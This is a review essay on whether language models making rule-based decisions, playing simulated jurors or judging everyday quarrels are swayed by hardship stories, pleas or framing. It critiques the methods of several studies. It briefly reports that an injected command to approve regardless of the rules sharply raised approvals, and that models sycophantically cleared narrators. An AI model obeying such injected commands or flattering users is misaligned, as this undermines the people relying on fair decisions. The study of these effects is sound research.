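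The other cases work the same way. In one, a student appeals a grade two days late with no supporting documents. In another, a patient complains of feeling unwell but has normal oxygen and heart rate. Each of the nine base cases has 18 variants, which combine three levels of emotional intensity, two writing styles and three conditions (story, neutral passage or changed fact). At the highest intensity, the polished story opens "I am pleading for your compassion in reviewing this case", and the clumsy one opens "Please help. Very bad time. Anxiety bad." Eight models answered each story and each neutral version 20 times, producing 16,564 usable answers. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B.

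The approval rate was 0.1 percentage points lower with the stories than with the neutral passages (h = 0.003). The 95% interval runs from −1.7 to +1.4 points, within the three-point margin that Chun and Elkins treat as practically zero. More intense stories had no larger effect. Verdicts differed in 2.9% of matched pairs, split almost evenly between more lenient and stricter verdicts.

The average includes three cases, out of nine, where the right answer is already yes and a sad story has nothing to add, which could hide an effect in the other six. In those six, where the right answer is no, the largest rise in approvals was 0.4 points.

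The models did less well on the positive control, in which Chun and Elkins changed a decisive fact. They gave the new correct answer 82.2% of the time overall and in 97% to 100% of runs in the financial and medical cases, but in only 44% and 55% of runs in two of the academic cases. If a model overlooks a student's new evidence about half the time, an unchanged answer after hearing the student's story is little evidence that it can resist the story. The finding is therefore solid for loans and triage but much weaker for grade appeals.

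Chun and Elkins later added five immigration cases about rules such as a sponsor's minimum income and the one-year deadline for claiming asylum. The stories raised approvals by 0.8 points, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.1, so the effect is probably real but very small. It came almost entirely from one small model, Llama-3-8B, which shifted by 6.1 points, while six of the other seven models did not shift at all. Llama-3-8B also passed only 45% of the checks with changed evidence, so it was bad at the task in general.

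No other team seems to have repeated this design in 2026 for benefits, asylum or parole decisions. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests models for anti-Muslim bias on loan files and refugee claims, so it varies who the applicant is rather than what has happened to them. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people decide parole, sometimes with a recommendation from an AI system, using a short record that gives age, sex, ethnicity and past offences but no life story.

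### Removing the safeguards

Chun and Elkins changed one part of the set-up at a time to test whether the models ignored the stories because the prompt told them to. They tested several other explanations the same way.

| Change | Explanation it tests | Shift in approvals, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to ignore the story, now labelled "applicant statement" | The models simply obeyed the instruction | +1.0 (−2.5 to +4.6) |
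| Story moved into the case file, among the facts | The models skipped a separate block of text | +1.1 (−2.5 to +4.8) |
| Story in the case file, and no rule against hardship stories | The rules gave the answer away | +2.4 (−1.1 to +5.8) |
| Answers in ordinary prose, not a fixed form | Listing the "ignored facts" on the form kept the story out | −0.8 (−4.2 to +2.8) |
| Unusual thresholds, such as a credit score of 723 | The models had memorised familiar cut-offs | +0.2 (−7.3 to +7.7) |
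| Base model instead of instruction-tuned models | Resistance doesn't depend on instruction tuning | −2.1 (−17.6 to +13.9) |

None of these shifts is distinguishable from zero, which counts against each explanation. But every interval extends beyond three points, so by Chun and Elkins's standard the tests do not show that the effect is practically zero. The third row matters most, because a real lender may well leave the applicant's letter in the file and have no rule about hardship. That row also has the largest estimated shift towards approval. A lender would want a bigger experiment before relying on this result.

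The test in the first row covered all eight models according to the main text, but only three open-source ones according to an appendix. The appendix may be left over from an earlier draft.

The base model failed to produce a usable answer 68.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% for two instruction-tuned models, so a model probably needs some instruction tuning to do this task at all. Only 152 usable answers remained, far too few to tell whether the base model was more easily swayed by hardship stories. The comparison models also came from different families, so they differed from the base model in more than tuning.

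Other results suggest that the models processed the stories but disregarded them. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, mentioned the story in all of its reasoning traces and rejected it as irrelevant. The models' decisions could still be changed. When Chun and Elkins inserted a command to approve regardless of the rules, approvals rose from 34% to 85%, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 was essentially unaffected.

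The researchers also had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write more manipulative stories. Approvals rose by only 0.6 points, but the reported flip rate was 43%, compared with 2.9% in the main experiment. That is close to the 45% expected if the paired answers were unrelated and each had a 34% chance of approval. The analysis most likely paired answers from different cases, but if the figure is right, those stories made the verdicts very unstable.

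### Are models a hundred times steadier than people?

Chun and Elkins compare their effect size, an h of 0.003, with values of 0.3 to 0.8 for people, and conclude that the models are roughly a hundred times steadier. This treats 0.003 as exact, but their interval includes a shift of 1.7 points, which is an h of about 0.035, only eight or nine times smaller than 0.3. The data still rule out an average effect as large as 0.3, which would raise approvals from 35% to about 50%.

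The human evidence in this comparison is weaker because none of the figures come from people who judged these nine cases. Most come from experiments on how wording affects choices. In the best known, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two responses to a disease outbreak. 72% chose the safe option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 22% did when they were described as lives lost. That experiment included no plea for mercy and no rule that determined the correct option.

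Chun and Elkins also cite Piñon and Gambara's *A meta-analytic review of framming effect* (2005) for an average d of 0.31 and list 230 results. The review's abstract reports 151 estimates from 51 studies, with an average d between 0.26 and 0.44 depending on the type of framing. The effect sizes are roughly similar, but they still come from describing an option as a gain or a loss, or a product by its good or bad side.

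The closest parallel is *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006), which combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Evidence that a judge had told jurors to disregard still affected their verdicts, although jurors may comply better if the judge explains why. *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025) quotes their finding that this happened with evidence favouring either side. But inadmissible evidence can be highly informative. An illegally obtained confession bears on whether the defendant did it, so a juror will find it much harder to ignore than an underwriter would find an applicant's anxiety, which has no bearing on the credit score. The effect found in jurors therefore probably overstates how far people would shift in the mortgage case.

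Sympathetic stories also don't always shift people's judgments. The federal judges in Klerman and Spamann's car case showed no measurable sympathy for either party. Chun and Elkins accept that the most important next step is to give people the same cases the models judged. Until someone does, the "hundred times" figure compares results from different tasks.

### People and models under the same rule

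In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 303 Americans and 13 models the same ten cases, each with an explicit rule, and asked whether to grant an exception. In one, a bank requires a credit score of at least 580, and an otherwise exceptional applicant has fallen below it because of economic hardship outside their control. In another, a family can get food stamps immediately only if its monthly income is $150 or less. When the income was $151, 79% of people provided the food stamps.

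The models usually refused. Each of the ten situations had six levels, such as different credit scores, making 60 combinations. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60, and less often than Google's Gemini models, the most flexible group, in 48.

This supports the view that models apply stated rules more strictly than people do, but it doesn't show that sympathy explains the difference. The loan case has no version without the hardship. People also made exceptions when there was no hardship. For example, 92% would buy flour for a friend's birthday cake at one cent over the friend's $10 limit. Many may have thought that such a small breach didn't matter.

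The airline case isolates the reason for the request better. A customer with a ticket that can't be changed wants to fly home early to say goodbye to their father. In different versions, he is leaving for places or events such as a holiday, a music festival, major surgery or a hospice. The rule and the breach stay the same, but people refused the request most often when he was leaving for a holiday and least often when he was leaving for a hospice. This looks like sympathy, which many airlines would probably want their staff to show.

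DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues treat the models' strictness as a defect, whereas Chun and Elkins treat similar strictness as a strength. Both can be right, depending on whether the organisation wants its rule to have exceptions. The strictness is also fairly easy to reduce. Further training on just 50 human answers with explanations cut the average gap between GPT-4o's refusal rates and people's from 42.6 points to 15.9. A model may therefore lose its resistance to hardship stories if a company trains it on its staff's decisions.

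### When no rule settles the case

Chun and Elkins tested three borderline cases that came slightly closer to open-ended judgment. In one, the applicant's credit score was exactly 680 and every other requirement was narrowly met. All the models approved with or without the story, since the case was close to the threshold but still required no judgment. In the academic case, a student had finished 40% of an assignment, and the model had to decide whether that was "substantial progress". The story raised approvals by 8.2 points. The interval runs from −1.5 to +17.9, so this could be chance, but Llama-3-8B shifted by 50 points and Grok 4.1 Fast by 37. Each model gave only about 20 answers per version, and there were many comparisons, so these figures justify a larger test but not much more.

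Medical triage provides a better contrast because it has been tested with and without an explicit rule. In Chun and Elkins's version, the rule is to prioritize a patient whose blood oxygen is below 92% or who meets another listed criterion. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models and ten physicians patient descriptions with no such rule and asked whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time on the original descriptions, slightly more often than individual physicians did. When the wording became more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points, much more than the physicians' did, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 16.

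Emotional wording might be a real clinical sign, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13, while the physicians gained 0.8. The physicians' figure shows little, because the cases were chosen for the steadiness of their judgments. The models' losses are more informative and make it hard to claim that models are generally steadier than people. However, the two triage studies used different models and texts, so the missing rule may not be the only reason their results differ.

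Studies of other tasks also suggest that an explicit rule matters. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that models marking exams agreed closely when they had a marking scheme, but gave higher scores and agreed less without one. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) asked models to rank homeless households for scarce housing, and the rankings varied between runs and between models. Neither study tested hardship stories, but a model whose answers already vary this much has more room to be influenced by such a story. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had models act as jurors and found that a defendant's remorse made some more lenient and others harsher.

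### What an uninformative story leaves out

When a lender sets a minimum credit score, the right decision doesn't depend on the applicant's letter. Whoever judges a quarrel between flatmates has no such rule and must decide which facts matter, and how much, from the narrator's account alone. A model could therefore refuse every mortgage applicant with a score of 672 and still side with whichever flatmate tells the sadder story.

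Chun and Elkins wrote stories that had no bearing on the decision, so that any shift could only come from emotion. That is the right design for detecting bias, but it excludes stories that ought to count. Dana's rent deadline may reduce her blame because it is evidence of why she took the wallet. A story without such evidence is only a plea for compassion, which a model can correctly ignore. A model could therefore pass all of these tests by disregarding whatever people say about their own lives. In *Eddings*, the Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the lower courts had similarly disregarded the defendant's violent childhood.

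The stories in the asylum case described torture and persecution, and none of the eight models shifted its judgment, which was correct under the deadline they had been given. But US asylum rules have long excused a late claim when serious illness or disability, including the effects of past persecution, caused the delay. Under those rules, the same story might contain the applicant's legal argument. Chun and Elkins tried to avoid rules with such exceptions, and they acknowledge that emotion and evidence are harder to separate in immigration law.

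A more demanding test would give a model the same story under two rules. One lender would require a score of 680 from everyone, and the other would accept a score as low as 660 from applicants who had recently lost their jobs. If the letter from the applicant with a score of 672 mentioned a documented redundancy, the model should refuse the loan under the first rule and approve it under the second.

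## Simulated juries and defendants' pleas

Jurors, like mortgage lenders, apply rules, because the law defines each offence. But the facts are often disputed, and the defendant may be the only person who can say what happened. A plea to the jury can therefore contain evidence as well as emotion, which makes a changed verdict harder to interpret than an approved mortgage.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Cho-Ying Wu, Bosch, September 2026) introduced JuryBench, which tests such pleas on 20 models. One of them, GPT-5.4, also wrote the 500 American criminal cases. It was told to make them highly controversial, with conviction slightly more likely than acquittal. For each case it wrote two defendants with contrasting backgrounds, and gave each a statement of about 15 sentences in which the defendant asks the jury to acquit. A practising lawyer reviewed the material and sent 67 cases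 back for rewriting.

Each model then played 12 jurors, ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and each juror judged every defendant with and without the statement. That makes 480,000 verdicts. (Wu reports 432,000, which would be the total for 18 models.)

In one case, a woman's partner dies of a single stab wound during a late-night argument in her apartment. Her fingerprints are on the knife, and he had apparently sent her threatening messages. In her statement, she tells the jury that she was terrified, that he came at her with a bottle, and that she is "sorry beyond words" but never planned to kill him.

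### The severity scale

Each juror picks a verdict from a list written for the case, either "not guilty" or the most serious charge proved. The lawyer gave every charge a severity score from 0 to 15. A score of 0 means not guilty, 1 to 5 covers minor offences that usually carry at most a year in prison, and anything higher is a felony. The statement effect is the severity of a juror's verdict without the statement minus the severity with it, so a positive number means the statement made the juror more lenient.

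Suppose manslaughter scores 10 and second-degree murder 13 (both scores are invented), and all 12 jurors in the stabbing case convict of manslaughter when they see no statement. With the statement, one acquits, two convict of murder and nine don't change. The effects are +10 for the juror who acquits, −3 for each of the two who convict of murder and 0 for the rest, for an average of +0.33. The jury therefore counts as more lenient, although twice as many jurors became harsher as became milder. It helps to count the changes in each direction as well as calculate the average.

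The choice between murder and manslaughter is still a question of guilt, because the two offences have different elements.

### Harsher more often than milder

Between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model. After the plea, 15 of the 20 models became harsher on average. The table shows seven models, including both extremes.

| Model | Milder | Harsher | Unchanged | Average effect |
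|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% | +0.55 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 14.1% | 9.1% | 76.8% | +0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.4% | 7.0% | 85.5% | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% | −0.11 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.9% | 16.3% | 67.8% | −0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% | −0.39 |
| Qwen3 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 69.9% | −0.59 |

These averages are small on a 15-point scale, but they combine many cases with no change and some with large changes. A plea that moves one verdict in ten from acquittal to conviction for a serious felony matters a lot to the defendants in those cases.

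Wu compares the unchanged verdicts with a well-known rule that about 80% of jurors decide after the opening statements, and suggests that models have a similar inertia. The comparison doesn't work. Lawyers usually trace the rule to Kalven and Zeisel's *The American Jury*, but Zeisel later called it a hoax. A model given the case with the plea also has no earlier verdict to keep, because it wasn't given the version without the plea.

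### Remorse read as an admission

Wu attributes the harsher verdicts to some simulated jurors treating remorse as an admission. Many of their written reasons contain phrases such as "Though feeling regretful, he did admit". Other jurors found a plea inconsistent with the evidence or thought it performative. People can react the same way. Greberman and Berryessa (2025) note in *The Double-Edged Sword of Remorse and Emotions* that remorse can also communicate guilt or manipulation.

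A model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what changed its verdict, especially here, because Wu had the models check each verdict against its reasons and answer again if the two didn't match. A better test uses the lawyer's ratings of how emotional and how remorseful each statement was, on scales from 1 to 5. Wu fitted a regression for each model and found that more emotional statements went with milder verdicts in a modest majority of them. Remorse had no clear relationship with verdicts in about half the models, and it went with milder verdicts in most of the rest. In Grok and a few GPT models, it went with harsher verdicts. The admission theory may fit Grok and those GPT models, but it can't explain most of the 15 models that became harsher.

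The third factor in the regression, the match between the juror's and defendant's backgrounds, predicted the effect of a plea more consistently than emotion or remorse. GPT-5.4 gave every juror a political score from −5 (conservative) to +5 (liberal), and scored each defendant on the same scale by which kind of juror would feel closer to someone with that background. The match is the product of the two scores, so a defendant at +4 has a match of +12 with a juror at +3 and −12 with a juror at −3. In most models, a plea helped significantly more when the match was high, and a high match did not significantly reduce the benefit in any model.

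A second analysis tested combinations of these factors. The combination of emotion and remorse was significant in eight of the 20 models, but adding the match between the defendant's background and the juror produced no significant result in any of them. These results only partly support Wu's conclusion that pleas work best when they are emotional and remorseful and come from a defendant whose background suits the juror.

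### Twelve people and 25 cases

Wu also asked 12 Americans with no legal training to judge 25 of the more ordinary cases, first without the statement and then with it. They left 70% of their verdicts unchanged and became harsher on average, with a statement effect of −0.29. When they gave a harsher verdict, they most often explained that remorse suggested guilt. Harsher verdicts were significantly associated with more remorseful statements, and milder verdicts with more emotional ones.

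The overall shift is much less certain. About 50 of the 300 verdicts became harsher and 40 became milder, and a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Van Doorn and Kunst's review of the experiments on people, *The 'emotional defendant effect'*, suggests that showing emotion may help defendants, so Wu's 12 participants may not be typical. The participants also gave both verdicts in succession, so they knew exactly what had changed, whereas the models judged the two versions separately. Nearly all the participants described themselves as politically moderate, so Wu could not test whether a match in background affects people as it seems to affect models.

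The same 25 cases show how much the averages depend on the choice of cases. Grok 4.3 was clearly more lenient after pleas in the full set (+0.31) but clearly harsher in this subset (−0.31). Gemini 3.1 Pro's effect was −0.05 in the full set and −0.58 in the subset.

### Would the verdicts have changed anyway?

Wu does not report asking any model the same question more than once, so JuryBench has no measure of how much a model's verdicts vary by chance. This variation is greatest in close cases, and JuryBench's cases are close by design. Only three of the 500 produced the same verdict from every model and juror.

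Two other studies give a rough idea of the possible noise. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three older models which side should win in 500 real appeals on which the judges had disagreed, repeating each question 20 times. Even at a temperature of zero, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. One differing answer out of 20 was enough to count as a conflict, so any two individual answers would conflict at most about half as often, or at most roughly 5%, 22% and 25% of the time. In JuryBench, between 14% and 32% of verdicts changed, so noise could account for a small part of the changes in one model and most of them in another.

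In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had newer models, including two from JuryBench, pick the better of two written answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its choices between identical runs on one set of questions, but it changed 26% of its JuryBench verdicts after a plea. If its verdicts are nearly as consistent across identical runs, the pleas caused most of those changes. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which changed about 5% of its choices overall, changed about 40% on the items where its choices varied at all, and JuryBench may consist largely of such items.

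The direction of the changes is a better test of whether a plea has an effect. If it had none, random changes would make verdicts milder about as often as harsher. Each model gave 12,000 pairs of verdicts, but the 24 pairs from each case may be correlated. Even if each case counted as a single observation, the margin of error on the gap between harsher and milder changes would be only four or five points. Harsher changes led by about six points for Claude Opus 4.6 and eight for Qwen3, while milder changes led by about ten for Gemini 3 Flash. These three shifts are very unlikely to be noise.

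The headline finding that 15 models were harsher is weaker than it appears. In five of them (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2 Instruct and Kimi K2.5), the numbers of harsher and milder changes differ by less than 0.6 points. Their averages are negative because the harsher changes were larger, and the size of each change depends on how one lawyer scored the charges.

Even if the shift is real, the plea alone may not have caused it. When the prompt included a statement, it also instructed jurors to "especially consider the speech from the defendant" and added that the speech might affect their view of his remorse and intent. The version without a statement omitted these instructions. It also had no neutral passage of similar length, unlike Chun and Elkins's experiments.

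### Pleas that add facts

The lawyer had instructions to reject statements that introduced decisive new facts, but some statements seem to have added important ones anyway. In a bribery case, a Claude Haiku juror who would have acquitted without the plea convicted after reading it, citing "the financial and transactional evidence and his own admission". If the defendant did admit something, the juror was responding to evidence and may have been right to convict.

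New facts can help the defendant too. One woman, accused of concealing her knowledge of a murder weapon, told the jury that she had wanted to protect her family from retaliation. A Gemini 3 Flash juror then changed its verdict to not guilty. Fear of retaliation can be relevant to a defence of duress, though usually only if the threat is immediate, so this verdict isn't clear evidence of sympathy either. The stabbing case has both problems. The woman's account of the bottle supports self-defence, while "I only thought about making him stop" nearly concedes that she used the knife. Narrators who justify themselves in everyday quarrels can also reveal facts that count against them.

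Under the four questions, most of these pleas bear on what happened or why, as well as on the jurors' feelings. JuryBench measures the combined effect of a plea's content and its emotion. To separate the two, an experimenter could add a third version in which the defendant makes the same claims and admissions in a flat tone. Comparing this version with the emotional one would show the effect of the emotion, and comparing it with no statement would show the effect of the content.

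### Whose judgment is it?

In JuryBench, models always answer as an assigned juror. The system prompt describes the juror, such as a 28-year-old law firm assistant in Chicago who has attended Black Lives Matter protests, and the task prompt adds that this background may affect the decision. A model that favours defendants from a similar background could therefore be portraying the juror well. The match effect is evidence of how models simulate such jurors, and it doesn't show that a model asked for its own verdict would favour anyone. Running the same cases without juror profiles would help show whether it would, but Wu reports no such run.

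We may not learn much about real jurors from the profiles either. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, asked about 1,200 Americans eligible for jury service to rate, from 0 to 10, how much a co-defendant's confession made them more likely to find a man guilty of robbery. They then gave three models each person's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education, and asked the models to predict the rating. On average, GPT-4.1 was off by 2.52 points, Gemini 2.5 by 2.93 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 3.36. Ignoring the demographics and guessing the average human rating for everyone would have been off by 2.03 points, less than any of the models.

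Claude's ratings were also 2.34 points too low on average, and Gemini's were 0.81 too high. In earlier informal trials, Harrington and Stillwell noticed that models tended to give jurors stereotyped opinions, such as a Latina nurse who worried about discrimination and a white veteran who stressed law and order. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found a similar weakness on political questions. On one environmental issue, 32% of simulated people aged 60 and over chose the first of two options, the lowest share of any group. In the human survey, 53% of that age group chose it, a higher share than among people in their twenties.

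GPT-5.4 also wrote the cases, defendants, pleas and jurors, and was then one of the models that judged the cases. It wrote one defendant in each pair to fit a common stereotype and the other to contradict it. If it relied on the same stereotypes to create the jurors, they would match the defendants more neatly than jurors do in any real courtroom. One advantage of invented cases is that no model can have memorised their outcomes.

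### A sexual assault trial with one or five accusers

In an earlier experiment, *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) gave an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The transcript was written for people, and Bailey Fraser and colleagues (2023) had already given it to mock jurors. According to *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?*, those jurors were 752 university students. Across versions of the case, the defendant was Black or white, and a dentist or a landscaper. He faced one accuser or five, and the report came 5, 20 or 35 years after the alleged assault. Each model judged all 24 combinations 32 times, for 2,304 responses across the three models.

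The models convicted in 21% of responses and the students in 49%, even though the models rated the defendant's guilt as slightly more probable on average (about 64%, against the students' 59%). The models apparently applied a higher threshold for conviction. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the threshold was about 74% for the models and about 60% for the students. The criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt is usually thought to be higher than either.

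| Change to the case | Effect on the odds of a guilty verdict from the models | Effect on the students |
|---|---|---|
| Five accusers instead of one | 18 times as high | More guilty verdicts |
| White defendant instead of Black | 1.6 times as high | More guilty verdicts |
| Dentist instead of landscaper | 1.25 times as high | No robust effect |
| Report after 5 years instead of 35 | 1.6 times as high | No robust effect |

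Since 21% of all verdicts were guilty, the first row corresponds to conviction rates of very roughly 3% with one accuser and 39% with five. Sun and colleagues call this a logical fallacy, which seems too strong, because several independent accusations make guilt more likely. US federal courts can admit evidence of other sexual assaults for that reason. The race and occupation effects are harder to defend, although both are much smaller.

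The occupation effect also depended on how Sun and colleagues asked the question. When o1 compared two transcripts side by side that differed only in the man's job, it always picked the landscaper as more likely to be guilty. Models generally showed the opposite pattern when they judged one transcript at a time.

The models also differed greatly from one another, which the 21% doesn't show. Sun and colleagues write that the models did not differ significantly in how often they convicted, but in their regression tables, Claude's odds of convicting a landscaper are under 2% of o1's. Claude hardly ever convicted anyone, so the results on verdicts come almost entirely from the two OpenAI models.

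Sun and colleagues conclude that the models were more consistent than people, because the models' probability ratings varied less than half as much. But, as with Posner and Saran's judges, many runs of one model are not equivalent to many people. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) makes the same point. A closer comparison would be with one student who judged the same transcript 32 times.

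This experiment shows that models which seldom convict can still respond to a defendant's race and occupation. It didn't vary the defendant's plea or backstory, so it can't show whether sympathy affects the models.

### Three chatbots acquit a teenager

In *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025), the University of North Carolina School of Law describes a mock trial it held on 24 October 2025 with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. Henry Justus, a 17-year-old Black student, was on trial for helping to rob a younger white student. The victim testified that Justus stood behind him with a "menacing" stare while another boy demanded money. Justus testified that he had never moved towards the victim and knew nothing about a robbery. Law students argued the case live, and the organisers gave the chatbots a written version of the testimony.

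ChatGPT leaned towards conviction at first, Claude favoured acquittal, and Grok was "torn". After several rounds of discussion, all three voted not guilty because the prosecution had not proved that Justus shared the robber's intent. Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed the trial, based it on a real case in which he defended a boy. The judge quickly convicted the boy, and an appeal court upheld the conviction.

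The event doesn't show that the chatbots saw past a prejudice that had misled the judge, or that they felt sorry for Justus. They heard the case only once, so nobody knows how often they would convict if they heard it again. There was also no version in which Justus was white or gave no testimony. The real judge heard different witnesses in person, and the fictional version came from the lawyer who had lost the real case. The chatbots also gave an ordinary legal reason for their verdict, that standing near a robbery doesn't by itself make someone an accomplice.

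The three acquittals were also not independent, because ChatGPT changed its position after reading the others' arguments. Models in other simulated juries have been much less ready to change their votes. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) had models re-enact the jury room from the film *12 Angry Men*. The most common outcome was a hung jury, and the other jurors generally did not change their votes in response to the lone dissenter.

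## Everyday disputes told in different ways

There is no fixed rule for settling a quarrel between flatmates, so a sympathetic story can change the verdict more easily than in a mortgage application or a criminal trial.

### A forum that gives verdicts

On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Commenters reply with one of five abbreviated verdicts, mainly YTA ("You're the Asshole") and NTA ("Not the Asshole", meaning the other party is to blame). Each post gives researchers a realistic, one-sided story with a human verdict, and people now ask chatbots the same sort of question.

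The crowd's verdict is a convenient reference point, but it can be wrong. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, treated the top comment as the right answer and found that eight models cleared the narrator in 42% of the posts where that comment blamed them. One of these narrators couldn't find a bin in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. GPT-4o praised the narrator's intention to clean up, while the top comment said visitors should take their rubbish home.

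Some of these disagreements may be reasonable differences of opinion. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) showed similar posts to about 200 Americans. Even when both the top comment and a model had blamed the narrator, participants disagreed with both 27% of the time. A cleaner test compares one model's judgments of the same conflict told in different ways.

### Rewording 2,939 quarrels

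Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran that test on 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025, a period they chose to reduce the chance that the models had seen the posts in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 altered versions of each post. Three contained a trivial edit, such as an added sentence about the weather. Six contained a persuasion cue, a sentence meant to push blame towards or away from the narrator. The last two changed the narration. One kept the first-person point of view but removed every trace of the forum, and the other retold the story in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person". Four other models then gave 129,156 judgments of the altered posts.

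| Model | Trivial edits | Persuasion cues | Point of view | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

In every model, the point-of-view rewrites changed far more verdicts than chance can explain. The average flip rate for trivial edits was below the average noise floor, so Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat those edits as noise. But GPT-4.1's flip rate after trivial edits was nearly twice its already strict floor. Some of the edits may not have been trivial. For example, one removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image.

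Even the point-of-view effect is smaller than the differences between models. Given the same post, two models disagreed 29% of the time on average.

Of all the flips, 58% changed whether the narrator was to blame at all, and the rest changed only how the models shared out the blame. Point-of-view rewrites shifted the verdict to blaming the narrator 1,852 times and to clearing the narrator 1,254 times, as one would expect if telling your own story on the forum earns you some sympathy. But most of these flips cancelled out, leaving a net shift toward blame of only about 2.5 percentage points across some 23,500 judgments.

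### Uncertain cases

Models changed their verdicts most often on posts where they were already inconsistent. To measure this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva put 200 of the original posts to each model 15 times and calculated the normalised entropy of its answers:

NE = −(1 / log 5) · Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers giving verdict k, one of five. The entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same verdict and 1 if it gives all five equally often. The predicted flip rate was between 15% and 25% at an entropy of 0.05, depending on the model, and between 35% and 55% at 0.4.

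This resembles the pattern in human juries, where extra-legal factors matter most in close cases, but much of it could be chance. An entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a split of about 65 to 35 between two verdicts, so two answers to the same text would differ about 45% of the time. At an entropy of 0.05, they would differ only about 3% of the time. The better evidence that wording matters therefore comes from posts where the models were nearly certain.

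The kind of verdict also matters, although the published figures conflict. For posts that a model first judged "no one at fault", the paper gives a flip rate of 30.2% in one passage and 54.0% in two others. The 30.2% may be a copying error, since it is identical to Qwen's point-of-view rate in the table. The 54.0% appears alongside rates of 50.6% for "all at fault", 29.8% for the narrator alone and 8.9% for the other party alone. These four rates can't be averages over the same judgments as the reported overall flip rate of 12.4%. The other party alone was to blame in 55.6% of the original verdicts, so the four rates imply an overall rate of at least 18%. The ranking is more believable than the numbers, with verdicts against the other party the most stable and verdicts that blamed everyone or no one the least.

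### The caffeinated tea

One narrator's girlfriend of three years often became very anxious after drinking caffeine. When she asked him to make her an Earl Grey, he asked if she was sure and tried to nudge her to change her mind. She felt judged. He ended his post by asking whether he was the asshole for questioning her decision.

Three of the four models found no one at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. After Gemini replaced the narrator's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models blamed him alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic", and Qwen called him "judgmental and unsupportive".

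A model that simply flattered its user should have moved the other way. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. People often do the same, and they may be partly right to. Unlike the new ending, the original showed that the boyfriend was willing to think he had been wrong. If blame responds to the attitude a person's conduct reveals, as Strawson argued, his certainty might count slightly against him. But he had said and done the same things while making the tea in both versions, so one changed sentence seems a poor reason to move from no fault to sole fault.

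Gemini was also instructed to delete any statement that contradicted the new cue, which removed the sentence "I felt bad for blowing up" from another narrator's account. The harsher verdicts may be partly a response to the missing remorse, and not only to the self-defence that replaced it.

The tea case is also extreme. Across all posts, self-defence raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone by 1.9 points. The largest shift from any cue was 4.3 points, when narrators reported that other people thought they were wrong. When verdicts flipped, cues meant to hurt the narrator led to blame 1,931 times and cleared the narrator 601 times. Even cues meant to help led to blame more often than they cleared the narrator, by 1,404 to 938. Trivial edits tended slightly towards clearing the narrator, so altering a post does not by itself explain the shift towards blame.

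Most of the six cues add evidence as well as rhetoric. "They've done this kind of thing before" clearly does. "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" is weaker evidence, but it is still evidence because the narrator's friends may know things that the post leaves out. The self-defence cue reports no new event, so it is the best of the six for testing the effect of presentation, apart from the problem of what it replaced.

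### What else changed with the point of view

Switching from "I" to "the main person" may account for only a few percentage points of the "point of view" effect. Third-person rewrites flipped 27.3% of verdicts, but first-person rewrites flipped 21.3% even though they kept the same narrator telling the same events. In one first-person rewrite, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?"

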